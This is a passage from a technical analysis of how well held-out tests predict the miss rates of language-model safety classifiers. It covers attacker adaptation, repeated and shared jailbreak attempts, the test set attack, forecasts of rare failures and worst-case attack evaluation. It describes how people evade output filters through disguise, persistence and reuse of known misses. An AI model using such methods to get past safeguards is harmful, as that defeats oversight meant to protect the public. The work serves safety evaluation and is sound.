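The sensitivity condition requires that a small change in the classifier produce only a small change in the traffic. Perdomo and colleagues give an example where this fails. A model predicts a number between 0 and 1, and the outcome is 1 if the prediction is below one half and 0 otherwise. With repeated retraining, the prediction alternates between 1 and 0 forever, with a squared error of 1 each time. A constant prediction of one half would have an error of 1/4, but retraining never reaches it.

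The same thing can happen to a screening classifier. Suppose a developer can build three versions with the same false alarm rate. Everyone who wants harmful content sends whichever form of request the deployed version misses more often. If it misses both forms equally often, they send the plain one because it takes less work.

| Version | Plain missed | Disguised missed | Form people send | Deployed miss rate | Best version for that traffic |
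|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned to plain | 1% | 40% | Disguised | 40% | Tuned to disguised |
| Tuned to disguised | 40% | 1% | Plain | 40% | Tuned to plain |
| Compromise | 10% | 10% | Plain | 10% | Tuned to plain |

If the developer keeps retraining on the latest traffic, she alternates between the two specialised versions. Each new version has a miss rate of 1% on a held-out sample of that traffic, but misses 40% once she deploys it. No version in the table is stable. Even the compromise, which is the optimal version, is unstable because the version tuned to plain outputs looks better on the traffic that the compromise attracts.

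Dalvi and colleagues observed a similar cycle when they let their simulated spammer and filter respond to each other repeatedly. They never reached an equilibrium, and the filter's results alternated between two values. The features the spammer exploited in one round stopped being useful in the next, so the spammer dropped them, which made them useful again a round later.

Real traffic could be smoother than this. Each person in Hardt and colleagues' model either changes a case or leaves it alone, but if people differ in their starting points and in how much effort a change takes, they will switch at different times and total traffic will change gradually. Published methods make the change more abrupt, because a method that works becomes easy for everyone to use at about the same time. Websites where users vote for successful jailbreaks, like the one that supplied templates for *JailbreaksOverTime*,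 help these methods spread faster.

An attack method can also spread while the classifier stays the same. A distribution map cannot represent this because, as Kehrenberg and colleagues explain, it gives only the distribution after people have finished responding. They describe an extension in which the next distribution depends on both the current one and the model. In the earlier example, if the share of disguised outputs moves halfway from its current level to 60% each week, the miss rate rises from 0.5% to 2.2% after one week, 3.0% after two and 3.4% after three. An accurate test from the first few days could therefore soon be out of date.

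People may not choose their best response. The survey *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning* (Podimata, 2025) reports that standard algorithms for strategic classification are brittle when people depart from the assumed behaviour. Some methods need only a limit on how far people can change their features. A developer who can set such a limit but cannot predict which changes people will make within it can measure the worst-case risk, which is the expected loss when each case is replaced by the most damaging version allowed.

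### Regret instead of a fixed distribution

The online version of strategic classification has no fixed distribution. In *Strategic Classification from Revealed Preferences*, Dong, Roth and colleagues (2017) consider a learner who deploys a new classifier in every round. An adversary picks the next person, who may alter their features in response to that classifier. The learner sees the resulting features and then the true label, but never the original features or the person's cost of changing them.

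Since there is no distribution over which to average, they compare her total loss with that of the best single classifier in hindsight. The difference is called Stackelberg regret:

sum over t of loss(f_t, person t's response to f_t) − the smallest possible sum over t of loss(f, person t's response to f),

where one classifier f has to serve for all the rounds in the second sum. Ordinary regret would test f on the cases that actually arrived. Stackelberg regret tests it on the cases that would have arrived if f had been deployed.

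In the table, a developer who always deploys the compromise version receives plain outputs and misses 10% of them. The version tuned to plain outputs would have missed only 1% of them, so her ordinary regret is 9 percentage points per round. But people would have sent that version disguised outputs, and it would have missed 40% of them. Her Stackelberg regret, which accounts for this change, is zero. Podimata cites a proof that in some settings, every algorithm with low regret of one kind has high regret of the other.

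Dong and colleagues give an efficient algorithm for linear classifiers whose average Stackelberg regret shrinks towards zero for a broad family of costs. Standard online methods can fail badly in this setting. The halving algorithm, for example, starts with a list of candidate classifiers that includes a perfect one, follows the majority vote, and crosses off every candidate that was wrong. Normally, each mistake eliminates at least half of the list, so with 1,024 candidates it makes at most ten mistakes. Ahmadi, Blum and Yang (2024) show in *Fundamental Bounds on Online Strategic Classification* that it can make a mistake in every round once people respond to the classifier. Their repaired version limits the number of mistakes, but the limit grows in proportion to the number of alternatives a person can switch to, and no deterministic method can avoid some dependence on that number.

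Unlike any held-out estimate, a regret guarantee holds even when an adversary chooses the people the classifier faces, but it doesn't predict the classifier's miss rate. If the best available classifier would miss 30% of harmful outputs after people respond to it, the developer can have zero regret and still miss 30%.

### Could the classifier deter people instead?

So far, the response has mostly made the held-out estimate too low. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in a survey also called *Performative Prediction*, split the deployed risk into two parts. Applied to a first release, their identity is

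R_{D(f)}(f) = R_{D0}(f) + [R_{D(f)}(f) − R_{D0}(f)].

The held-out set estimates the first term. The bracketed expression is the effect of attackers' response to the classifier. This effect can be negative, because a classifier might discourage people who would otherwise have got harmful content past it.

Deterrence reduces harm more reliably than it reduces the miss rate. In the two-form example, 10,000 harmful outputs before release would include 9,500 plain ones, of which the classifier misses 19, and 500 disguised ones, of which it misses 31. Suppose that nine tenths of the people behind the plain outputs give up because the classifier keeps blocking them, and nobody else changes anything. That leaves 1,450 harmful outputs with about 33 misses, so the number of misses falls by about a third while the miss rate rises from 0.5% to 2.3%. The rate rises because people whose attempts fail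 are more likely to leave, so those who stay are disproportionately people whose attempts succeed.

The miss rate itself falls only if the classifier drives away mainly the people whose outputs it tends to miss. This could happen if disguising a request takes so much effort that a few failures discourage them. In the example, the classifier still blocks about 94% of disguised outputs. The held-out estimate can also be too high if the harmful examples came from expert red-teamers and the public is less skilled.

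Dalvi and colleagues' table includes a case where the spammer's response helped the filter. Under the first cost assumption, the adversary-aware filter missed 93 spam messages and raised no false alarms, compared with 94 misses and 2 false alarms for the standard filter with no adversary. The spammer was so predictable that spam rarely arrived unaltered, so the filter could safely accept legitimate messages that resembled unaltered spam. A developer seems unlikely to predict the public's behaviour this well. When the people seeking the content are persistent, the estimated miss rate is more likely to be too low than too high, because adaptation and the departure of unsuccessful users both raise the actual rate.

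### Does secrecy prevent adaptation?

Most of these models assume that people can see the classifier, but companies usually keep theirs private. Kehrenberg and colleagues agree that users rarely know a model's exact parameters and more often react to its predictions. Hardt and colleagues argue that secrecy is not a robust solution, since information can leak and outsiders can often learn about a classifier from its decisions. Users learn something about a screening classifier each time they see it stop an answer.

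Secrecy also makes the response harder for the developer to predict. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (2021) studies people who respond to their own estimate of a hidden classifier. The paper finds that assuming they respond to the real classifier can mislead the developer, even when their estimate is good. Podimata explains that the "price of opacity", the extra error from hiding the classifier, can be positive or negative depending on the conditions.

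*Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (Shao, Xie and Yang, 2025) models people who know only past classifiers and respond to a weighted average of them, in which each classifier counts γ times as much as the one that came after it. Hiding the current classifier can multiply the worst-case number of mistakes by 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 if γ is 0.9, or by the number of different original cases that can be altered into the same case.

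This is weak evidence against secrecy for screening classifiers, because the bounds describe the worst-case sequence of people and count mistakes about deserving people who misjudged what the classifier would accept. Most harmless users of a language model are not trying to tailor their prompts to the classifier. Secrecy probably slows adaptation, which would keep the held-out estimate useful for longer. But it does not justify treating D(f) as equal to D0, because people can copy what worked for others without knowing why.

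### Why false alarm estimates may hold up better

Most people whose outputs are harmless are never flagged by the classifier, so they have no reason to change what they ask for. If the distribution of harmless outputs stays the same after release, the held-out false alarm rate remains an unbiased estimate of the deployed rate, however much the harmful outputs change. The miss rate from the same test can be a much less reliable forecast, because it depends on the harmful outputs.

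Podimata notes that most work on strategic classification allows everyone to adapt to the classifier. That makes sense for loans and college admissions, where good applicants also want to be accepted. Dong and colleagues argue that it is a poor fit for spam, because the best filter might then be accurate only if legitimate senders also altered their mail to get past it. In their model, as in Dalvi and colleagues' model, only spammers adapt. This is why the standard filter's false alarms stayed at 2 of 2,412 in every row of the spam table while its misses rose from 94 to as many as 481. Because the constant false-alarm count follows from assuming that harmless users don't adapt, it is not evidence for that assumption, which only measurements on real traffic can test.

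Harmless traffic may also change in response to the classifier. A nurse whose question about overdoses gets blocked may rephrase it, which lowers the false alarm rate, or stop using the service, which removes a kind of question the classifier handles badly. Both responses make the held-out estimate of the false alarm rate too high. Harmless traffic can also change for reasons unrelated to the classifier, and Fomin's results on unfamiliar emails show how much that alone can raise the false alarm rate.

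The developer's reaction may matter more than any of these. If she lowers the threshold to catch more disguised outputs, the false alarm rate will rise even though harmless users haven't changed their behavior. She can measure that increase before deployment by testing the new threshold on harmless examples that weren't used to choose it. She can't use the old harmful examples to measure how many misses the change will prevent, because attackers will respond to the new threshold too.

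## One error rate and many attempts

A miss rate of 0.5% applies to a single output, but someone who wants the blocked material can ask for it hundreds of times. So even if people never changed their requests in response to the classifier, the developer's figure would be a poor guide to how often a persistent person succeeds. In the simplest case, that person learns nothing from a failure and just tries again.

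Suppose the classifier misses each harmful output with probability p, independently of the others. It then blocks k of them in a row with probability (1 − p)^k, so the probability that at least one gets through is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

With p = 0.5%, the chance of at least one success is 4.9% for 10 attempts, 39% for 100, just over half for 139 and 95% for 598. The developer's exact interval for p, 0.24% to 0.92%, gives a range of 21% to 60% at 100 attempts. To keep one person's chance of success below 5% over 1,000 attempts, the developer would need a miss rate of about 0.005%. By the rule of three, establishing that rate would require the classifier to block about 58,000 harmful outputs in a row.

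An attempt here means a harmful output, and the language model will refuse some requests without producing one. If the model writes a harmful answer to only one request in ten, the chance of success per request is 0.05%, and an attacker needs about 1,390 requests instead of 139 for an even chance of success. The service can also limit k. If it suspends an account after ten blocked answers, that account's chance of success before suspension is about 5%.

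### The same average with different requests

The formula assumes that every request has the same p. Suppose instead that the classifier always misses the answers to one request in 200 and never misses the rest. The average miss rate is still 0.5%, but repeating a failed request doesn't help, because the classifier will catch the answer every time.

Real classifiers probably fall in between. In the middle row of this table, each request's miss rate is drawn from a beta distribution, a flexible family of distributions for quantities between 0 and 1. Its parameters are chosen so that answers to the same request have a correlation of 0.1, as in the earlier example of 20 answers per prompt.

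| How the misses are spread | Missed in 1 attempt | Missed at least once in 10 | In 100 | In 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every request has a miss rate of 0.5% | 0.5% | 4.9% | 39% | 99% |
| Miss rates vary, with a correlation of 0.1 | 0.5% | 3.4% | 11% | 19% |
| One request in 200 is always missed, the rest never | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.5% |

Any other spread with the same average miss rate gives a result between the top and bottom rows. As p grows, 1 − (1 − p)^k rises steeply and then flattens, so concentrating the misses on fewer requests lowers the average chance of success within k attempts. A held-out miss rate of 0.5% can therefore mean that anywhere from 0.5% to 39% of requests succeed within 100 attempts.

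The spread matters only to someone who keeps asking for the same thing. In all three cases, someone who would accept any harmful answer and draws a new request from the same distribution each time has a 39% chance of succeeding within 100 attempts.

A test with one output per request can't distinguish the cases, because the number of misses in 2,000 requests has exactly the same distribution in each. The developer needs at least two outputs per request. If every request has a 0.5% miss rate and she tries each of the 2,000 requests twice, she should expect about 20 to be missed exactly once and almost certainly none to be missed both times. If instead one request in 200 is always missed, she should expect about ten to be missed both times and none to be missed just once. *The Great Pretender* (2026) uses the same contrast for jailbreaks, comparing the usual success rate, which requires one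 success in k attempts, with a stricter one that requires all k to succeed.

### What happens when people measure it

Published figures for repeated attempts mostly concern language models without a separate output classifier. Two come from tests of prompt injection. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, a strong attack on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time in one attempt, 33.6% in ten and 63% in 100. The formula would give 38% for ten attempts and 99% for 100. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) gives a success rate against GPT-5.6 Sol of 3.1% for one attempt and 20.0% within 15, where the formula would give 38%. Repetition helped the attacker a great deal in both tests, but less than it would have if every case had been equally hard.

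*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five small models on 313 harmful requests without any jailbreak. Llama-3.1-8B's most predictable answer was harmful for 1.6% of the requests. After 10,000 randomly sampled answers to each request, 74.0% of the requests had produced at least one harmful answer. For the most resistant model, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

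These totals also depend on the judge used to decide whether an answer is harmful, and the judge's mistakes accumulate with repeated attempts. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers, it will record at least one success for 63% of requests after 100 answers each, even if the model never writes anything harmful. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 2-7B each of 50 harmful requests 100 times without changing the wording. A check for missing refusal phrases counted 100% of the requests as successful, a trained classifier counted 80%, and a larger language model counted 50%. An informal reading by hand gave about 42%. In the same study's test with one answer per request, the three automatic judges counted no successes.

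### Predicting a thousand attempts from a hundred

Making 1,000 attempts at every request takes a lot of compute, so researchers try to predict the result from fewer. The obvious method, which puts each request's measured success rate into the formula and averages over requests, tends to underestimate success. A request that fails all 100 attempts gets an estimated rate of zero, so its predicted chance of success stays at zero however many attempts are made, although its true rate could be as high as 3%.

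The requests that are hardest to jailbreak determine how quickly the average failure rate falls as attempts increase. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, examined jailbreaking results for 159 harmful requests. For each request, the chance that every attempt had failed shrank exponentially, as the formula predicts. The average of that chance across requests usually fell much more slowly, because after k attempts most of the remaining requests are those with a success rate below about 1/k. Schaeffer and colleagues proved that if the density of success rates close to zero is proportional to p^(b − 1), the share of requests not yet jailbroken falls roughly as k^(−b). With b = 0.5, making ten times as many attempts reduces that share to about a third of its previous value.

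Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, turned this into a forecast. They fit a beta distribution to the number of successes per request in n attempts. One of its two parameters, α, plays the role of b, and the forecast for N attempts is

1 − (share of requests unbroken after n attempts) × (n/N)^α.

If 30% of requests succeed within 100 attempts and α is 0.3, the forecast for 1,000 attempts is 1 − 0.7 × 0.1^0.3, or 65%. Feng and colleagues tested the method on 159 requests, with three automated attacks, two models and two judges. They predicted the success rate at 1,000 attempts from 100 attempts per request, with an average error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for the obvious method. They also found that one attack succeeded less often than another with one attempt per request but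 overtook it by the fifteenth, so a single-attempt test can rank attacks, and presumably classifiers, in the wrong order.

Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) use a similar fit in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, but they direct more attempts at the requests that have succeeded least, because those matter most when k is large. They state that their assumptions exclude attackers who use earlier results to design the next attempt.

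### The test set attack

An adversary can also exploit the classifier's known mistakes. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) call this the test set attack in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*. The attacker submits ordinary, unaltered examples, perhaps from the test set itself, until the classifier gets one wrong, and can then submit that example again. Every classifier with a test error above zero is open to this attack.

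Gilmer and colleagues wrote about image classifiers trained to withstand tiny alterations to a picture. Many of these made more mistakes than ordinary classifiers on unaltered test images, so the test set attack could defeat them more easily.

Against a classifier with a miss rate of 0.5%, finding a first miss takes 200 harmful outputs on average, but reusing it takes only one. If copies of a known miss grow to a tenth of all harmful outputs, and the classifier misses every copy, its overall miss rate rises from 0.5% to about 10.5%. Copying works most reliably against a prompt classifier, which normally gives the same prompt the same score. With an output classifier, the model may answer the same request differently each time, so a copied request succeeds only at that request's own miss rate. Requests that the classifier always misses are therefore the most useful to share, although they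 don't help someone who repeats a single request.

The developer can add her ten known misses to the training data. But the classifier would have missed about 50 of the next 10,000 harmful outputs, and she has seen almost none of those.

Ian Goodfellow disagrees with his co-authors about how much test error matters for security. In a separate subsection, he argues that academic test sets often don't reflect the conditions a model will face in use, and that it also matters whether errors are easy to find, repeatable and shared between models. He would choose between classifiers by estimating how often an attacker will be present. In his example, one hardened image classifier is better than an undefended one only if attackers are present at least 7.1% of the time. Two classifiers can each miss ten outputs in 2,000 but differ greatly in how easily someone can reproduce the misses, and the average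 error rate doesn't show that difference.

### Forecasting failures too rare for the test

Even if nobody repeats or shares an attack, a large service handles enough queries for rare failures to occur. A failure that occurs once in a million queries will probably not appear in a test of 1,000, but a service that handles a billion queries will have about 1,000 such failures on average.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, forecast such failures by using more information from each test query. A query that gets a refusal still has some probability of getting a harmful answer, which they call its elicitation probability. In a large deployment, much of the risk comes from the few queries with the highest elicitation probabilities, so they forecast how high those will be:

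1. Estimate the elicitation probability p of each test query.
2. Convert it to a score, −log(−log p), which rises with p.
3. For the ten highest scores, plot the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least that high, and fit a straight line.
4. Extend the line to a share of 1/n, and convert the score there back to a probability. This is the forecast for the riskiest of n queries.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that studies the largest values in a sample. For many distributions, the logarithm of the share of values above a given score falls almost linearly once the score is high enough.

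Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, the top 1% have an elicitation probability of at least one in a million, and the top 0.1% at least one in 10,000. The exponent has gone from 6 to 4, a reduction of a third, for a tenfold rarer query. A straight line implies the same proportional reduction at every further step:

| Number of queries | Exponent | Forecast probability for the riskiest query |
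|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 | 4 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 2.67 | 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 | 1.78 | 1 in 60 |

Jones and colleagues tested this with requests for instructions on 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A language model wrote 100,000 queries for each substance, and the team forecast the results for large sets of queries from small ones. They compared their method with a simpler one that fits a log-normal distribution to all the test queries, not only the top ten. The errors are average distances on a logarithmic scale, converted here to factors:

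| Forecast | Test queries | Error of the extreme-value method | Error of the log-normal method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries | 100 to 1,000 | Factor of 50 | Factor of 250 |
| Share of queries above a set probability | 1,000 | Factor of 6 | Factor of 11,000 |
| Chance of at least one failure in 10,000 to 500,000 queries | 1,000 | Factor of 20 | Factor of 320 |

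Forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000 were within a factor of ten of the truth 86% of the time. The extreme-value method underestimated the highest probability in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the log-normal method. A typical error of a factor of 50 is large, but these probabilities can differ by a factor of millions, and a test with zero failures gives no estimate. Because the fitted line depends on only ten queries, a different test set can give a noticeably different forecast.

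### Estimating a probability of one in ten thousand

The method needs an elicitation probability for each query, and measuring a very low probability by sampling takes thousands of answers. In most of their tests, Jones and colleagues avoided this by computing the probability of one particular harmful answer, which leaves out every other answer that gives the same information.

Angell and colleagues use importance sampling to estimate the probability that a model will give any harmful answer. They alter the model's internal activations so that it produces harmful answers more often, sample from this altered version, and weight each harmful answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. Suppose the original model gives a certain harmful answer once in 10,000 times and the altered model gives it once in ten, so each occurrence has a weight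 of 1/1,000. If the answer appears 50 times in 500 samples from the altered model, the estimate is 50 × (1/1,000)/500, or one in 10,000, whereas 500 samples from the original model would probably have contained no harmful answer.

The weighted average is unbiased as long as the altered model can produce everything the original can. In the experiments, it matched estimates from ordinary sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples. It requires access to the model's weights, which a developer has. For a system with a screening classifier, she would count only the harmful answers that the classifier passes.

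Angell and colleagues then had another model reword 309 of the requests 25 times each, without trying to defeat any safeguards. For one request to Llama-3.1-8B, the estimated probability of a harmful answer was about one in 7 million with the original wording and one in 700 with the riskiest rewording. They used 30% of the reworded requests to forecast the highest probabilities among the other 70%, and the forecasts were accurate. However, the random split put versions of nearly every request in both parts, so the result is stronger evidence that the method can forecast for new wordings of familiar requests than for new requests.

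### When an adversary picks the queries

All these forecasts assume that deployment queries come from the same distribution as the test queries. Jones and colleagues state this assumption and limit their misuse tests to adversaries who do not adapt. Feng and colleagues warn that their fitted parameters may change if the distribution of requests does.

In the worked example, the riskiest of 100,000 queries gets a harmful answer one time in 60. In the forecast, this query turns up once in 100,000 draws. For 100 queries drawn at random from the tested distribution, the chance of at least one harmful answer is about 0.01%, if the fitted line holds for the whole tail. If somebody finds the riskiest query and 100 people send it, the chance is 81%. The two cases differ only in how often that query is sent, since the model, the queries and their elicitation probabilities are the same.

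A person who can use the results of earlier attempts to choose the next one may find that query in fewer than 100,000 attempts. They may also write a query that the tested distribution would never produce, and its elicitation probability could be far above the fitted line.

Jones and colleagues discuss searching for failures directly during evaluation instead of waiting for them to turn up. They point out that this search can find failures too rare to occur in practice, and can miss real ones if it covers the wrong kinds of input or stops too early.

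## Worst-case error and attacks fitted to the classifier

The worst-case risk is a classifier's average loss if every adversary searches perfectly for its mistakes. This is usually impossible to compute for text, but a developer can measure how often a particular attack succeeds, and the worst-case risk is at least that high.

### Three risks for one classifier

Let A(x) be the set of versions of a case x that an adversary could submit in its place, including x itself. The worst-case risk of a classifier f is

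W(f) = E[the largest loss(f(x′), y) over all x′ in A(x)],

where the average is over cases (x, y) from D0, the distribution before release. Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2019), in *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly*, call this the robust risk. If A(x) contains only x, it equals the ordinary expected risk. Adding more versions to A(x) can raise W(f) but never lower it.

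Suppose that harmful outputs fall into four groups, and that the classifier treats them as follows:

| Share of harmful outputs | As first written | After an easy rewording | After the most damaging allowed change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| 9% | Blocked | Missed | Missed |
| 20.5% | Blocked | Blocked | Missed |
| 70% | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
| Overall miss rate | 0.5% | 9.5% | 30% |

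The held-out set estimates the expected risk, which is 0.5%. The worst-case risk is 30%. The deployed risk depends on what people do. If half of them try the easy rewording and nobody finds anything better, the deployed risk is 0.5 × 0.5% + 0.5 × 9.5% = 5%.

The deployed risk cannot exceed the worst-case risk as long as the same people keep asking for the same things and A(x) covers everything they can do. This limit can fail if the mix of people changes. For example, if everyone behind the fourth group gives up and the others all find the most damaging change, the deployed miss rate is 100%, although W(f) is still 30%.

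### Allowed changes to images and to text

Most research on worst-case risk has dealt with image classifiers, where the allowed changes are easy to state. *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) cites a typical rule, which lets the adversary alter each pixel by at most 8 steps on a 255-step scale. The picture looks almost the same, so its correct label doesn't change. The same rule applies to every picture, and a program can search the allowed changes efficiently by following the gradient of the loss.

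For harmful text, A(x) should contain every text that still gives the person what they wanted. Distance from the original is a poor guide, because changing one quantity can make instructions useless, while a complete rewrite may preserve all of the information. Somebody therefore has to judge each version, and Rando and colleagues point out that even people struggle to do this if they lack the expertise to tell whether instructions would work.

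What the set includes is also a choice. If an adversary may replace a harmful output with any other harmful output, a single miss anywhere makes the worst-case risk 100%. Rando and colleagues mention the trivial attack of asking a model to repeat harmful text that the user has supplied. The output is harmful but gives the user nothing new, and there is no agreed standard for excluding such cases.

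An output classifier adds a complication, because users change their requests but the language model writes the text that the classifier reads. It is simpler to treat each harmful request q as a case, and to let A(q) contain every strategy the rules allow for obtaining the requested content within the permitted number of attempts.

### Learning to resist a fixed set of changes

Researchers can prove some guarantees when the set of allowed changes is specified in advance, but training a classifier to resist those changes can require far more data than training an ordinary one. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) studied two classes of points in d dimensions, each a round Gaussian cloud. They set the spread of the clouds so that one labelled example is enough to learn a classifier with at most 1% error. They then let an adversary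 shift every coordinate by up to ε. For a fixed ε, the number of examples needed to keep the worst-case error at 1% grows in proportion to √d, and no learning method can improve on this by more than a logarithmic factor. Going from 100 dimensions to 10,000 therefore raises the requirement roughly tenfold.

Intuitively, each coordinate provides only a little evidence about the class. An ordinary classifier can combine this evidence across thousands of coordinates, but an adversary can shift every coordinate slightly in the wrong direction, and the effects of those shifts also add up.

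Schmidt and colleagues found a similar gap with real images. They trained a network on CIFAR-10 to resist small pixel changes, and it learned to classify its training images correctly even under attack. Its accuracy on test images was about 87% without an attack and 47% with one. Training error under attack was a very poor guide to test error under attack, even though the network generalised fairly well to images that were not attacked.

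The extra data is not always needed. In a second model, where every coordinate is either +1 or −1, Schmidt and colleagues showed that linear classifiers again need many more examples, but that rounding each coordinate before classifying removes the difference. The survey *It Is All About Data* (2023) also reports that how much more data is needed depends on the distribution.

Montasser and colleagues proved that robust learning is possible for any class of classifiers with a finite VC dimension and any fixed set of allowed changes. With enough examples, a suitable method finds a classifier whose worst-case risk is close to the lowest in the class. But the number of examples needed is sometimes exponential in the VC dimension, and the method may have to return a classifier from outside the class.

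The second catch rules out the obvious approach of picking the classifier with the lowest worst-case error on the training sample. Montasser and colleagues constructed a class for which no method that chooses from within the class works, however large the sample. The class has a VC dimension of 1, the same as the simple threshold rules described earlier. Some classifier in the class has a worst-case risk of zero, but the examples aren't enough to identify which one.

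Testing a finished classifier is statistically much easier. For a fixed f and a fixed A, the largest loss on each held-out case is a number between 0 and 1. Its average over 2,000 cases is an unbiased estimate of W(f), with the same Hoeffding margin of 2.7 percentage points as before. But finding the largest loss for even one case is difficult, because it requires checking every strategy in A(q).

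### The success rate of a fixed attack procedure

A developer can run a limited search in place of the impossible one. Let a be an attack procedure that takes a harmful request, makes up to a stated number of attempts against the system, and either obtains the harmful content or fails. Let s(a, f) be the probability that the procedure succeeds against classifier f on a request drawn at random from a distribution Q. If the developer runs the procedure on n fresh requests from Q, the share of successes is an unbiased estimate of s(a, f).

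The proof is the same as for the held-out error rate, with "the attack succeeded" as the loss. However much the procedure adapts to the classifier, it does so within each case, so the distribution of requests stays the same and premise 1 still holds. Held-out sampling therefore works against an adaptive adversary, provided that the developer samples requests and lets the adversary adapt, instead of sampling finished attacks.

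*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes attack success rates as estimates of a probability that depends on a distribution of goals, a criterion for success and the conditions of the attack. The other premises also apply. Nobody may use the test requests to tune the attack or the classifier. The procedure should start afresh on each request, because otherwise its success rate will depend on how many requests came before.

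No procedure can do better than the best one the rules allow, so

s(a, f) ≤ W(f) for every allowed procedure a,

if Q is also the distribution of requests used to define W(f). Suppose that an attack succeeds on 20 of 400 fresh requests. The estimate of s(a, f) is 5%, with an exact 95% interval of about 3% to 8%. The lower end of that interval is also a lower limit for the worst-case risk. The upper end is not an upper limit for it, because a better procedure might succeed on 60% of requests, and running the first attack on a million more requests would not reveal this. A high success rate can therefore prove that a classifier is weak, but a low one can't prove that it is strong.

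Running several attacks raises the lower bound on worst-case error. The developer can treat six attacks as one combined attack that succeeds on a request whenever any of the six does. The share of held-out requests on which it succeeds is an unbiased estimate of the combined attack's success rate. Reporting only the highest of the six separate rates is riskier. That rate tends to overestimate the chosen attack's success rate because the attack may have been chosen partly for chance results on the sample, just as the lowest error among 100 classifiers tends to be an underestimate.

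The definition has to include the number of attempts. In one published comparison that Chouldechova and colleagues examined, an attack with an 89% success rate seemed far better than one with 31%, but the first had 392 attempts per request and the second had one. They also sent 160 unaltered requests to Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times each, at a setting that makes answers highly variable, and 83% of the requests produced at least one answer that counted as harmful. In an earlier study, the best of 17 jailbreak methods had scored 88% on the same model, with a slightly different judge.

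The inequality can fail if the judge makes mistakes. If the true success rate is s, and the judge recognises a share t of real successes and wrongly counts a share u of failures as successes, the measured rate will average t × s + u × (1 − s). Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two systems with a true success rate of 50% each. The judge is right 80% of the time on both, but the measured rates average 46% and 60% because its mix of mistakes differs between the two systems.

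Evaluations are especially prone to overstating the performance of output classifiers. Rando and colleagues note that a defence gets a perfect score by definition if it blocks everything the evaluation's own judge labels harmful. A judge that misses some of the same harmful outputs as the classifier also inflates the score, but to a lesser degree.

### Test sets built from a model of the attacker

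Biggio, Fumera and Roli (2017), in *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack*, proposed a way to build such tests systematically. Since an adaptive adversary violates premise 1 in ways that the designer cannot predict, they recommend a "what-if" analysis:

1. State the adversary's goal, such as getting as much spam as possible delivered.
2. State what the adversary knows: the training data, the features, the type of classifier, its exact parameters, or its responses to queries.
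3. State what the adversary can change, in how many examples and by how much.
4. Work out the best attack under those assumptions, apply it to the malicious test examples, and measure the error.

If the adversary alters only some of the malicious examples, the overall miss rate is a weighted average of the miss rates on altered and unaltered examples, just as the deployed risk of 5% in the four-group example is a weighted average.

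Biggio and colleagues tested spam filters against worst-case attacks, training on 10,000 emails and testing on the next 10,000. They compared eight filters, combining two learning methods with four vocabulary sizes. The simulated spammer knew each filter completely and could change up to a fixed number of words per message. These filters add up a weight for each word, so a program can find the most damaging changes exactly, which is rarely possible in text problems.

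Without an attack, the eight filters performed almost equally well. As the spammer was allowed to change more words, the filters' results diverged, and one performed clearly better than the rest. Once the spammer could change 30 to 50 words, depending on the filter, all the spam got through.

Their second example was a system that checks both a face and a fingerprint. At a setting that accepts 90% of genuine users, it accepted 0.1% of impostors in an ordinary test. That rose to 10% when impostors had a perfect copy of the face and to about 70% when they had a perfect copy of the fingerprint. Biggio and colleagues acknowledge that assuming perfect copies may be too pessimistic. Their method lets anyone who doubts an assumption change it and repeat the test.

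### Examples collected because they beat one classifier

Developers often save the attacks that defeated a classifier and reuse them as a test set. These examples were selected because the classifier missed them, so its miss rate on them is 100% by construction, whatever its average miss rate. Testing on them is therefore not a stricter version of held-out testing, though it may seem like one.

A test set of outputs that got past one classifier is also unfair for comparing that classifier with others. Suppose that classifiers F and G each miss 5% of harmful outputs, and that each misses 40% of the outputs that the other misses. On a set of outputs that got past F, the miss rate is 100% for F and 40% for G, so G looks much better. On a set of outputs that got past G, the rates are reversed. A retrained version of F can also look better than the original on the first set without having a lower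 average miss rate, because it misses different outputs.

Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, measured this effect with 18 language models on four tests of language understanding. Using each model in turn as the "adversary", they built simple classifiers on its internal representations and removed the test questions those classifiers answered correctly. On one test, where guessing gives about 33%, most models had scored 80% to 90%. After filtering with the strongest model, none scored above 45%.

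The filtering lowered every model's score, but the model used as the adversary lost the most. Nearly all the models fell in the ranking when tested on questions filtered against themselves, and none rose. The order of the other models also varied with the choice of adversary. Part of that instability is probably noise, since small changes in score can reorder models when the scores are compressed into a narrow range. Human annotators had also disagreed more on the remaining questions, so label errors would have had a larger effect.

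Phang and colleagues saw a similar pattern in questions that people had written to defeat a particular model. In two rounds of one collection, most models did about as well as chance, while the targeted model did markedly worse. This evidence is weaker because they examined only two targeted models. Running the same attack procedure afresh against each classifier, with the same requests and number of attempts, gives a fairer comparison.

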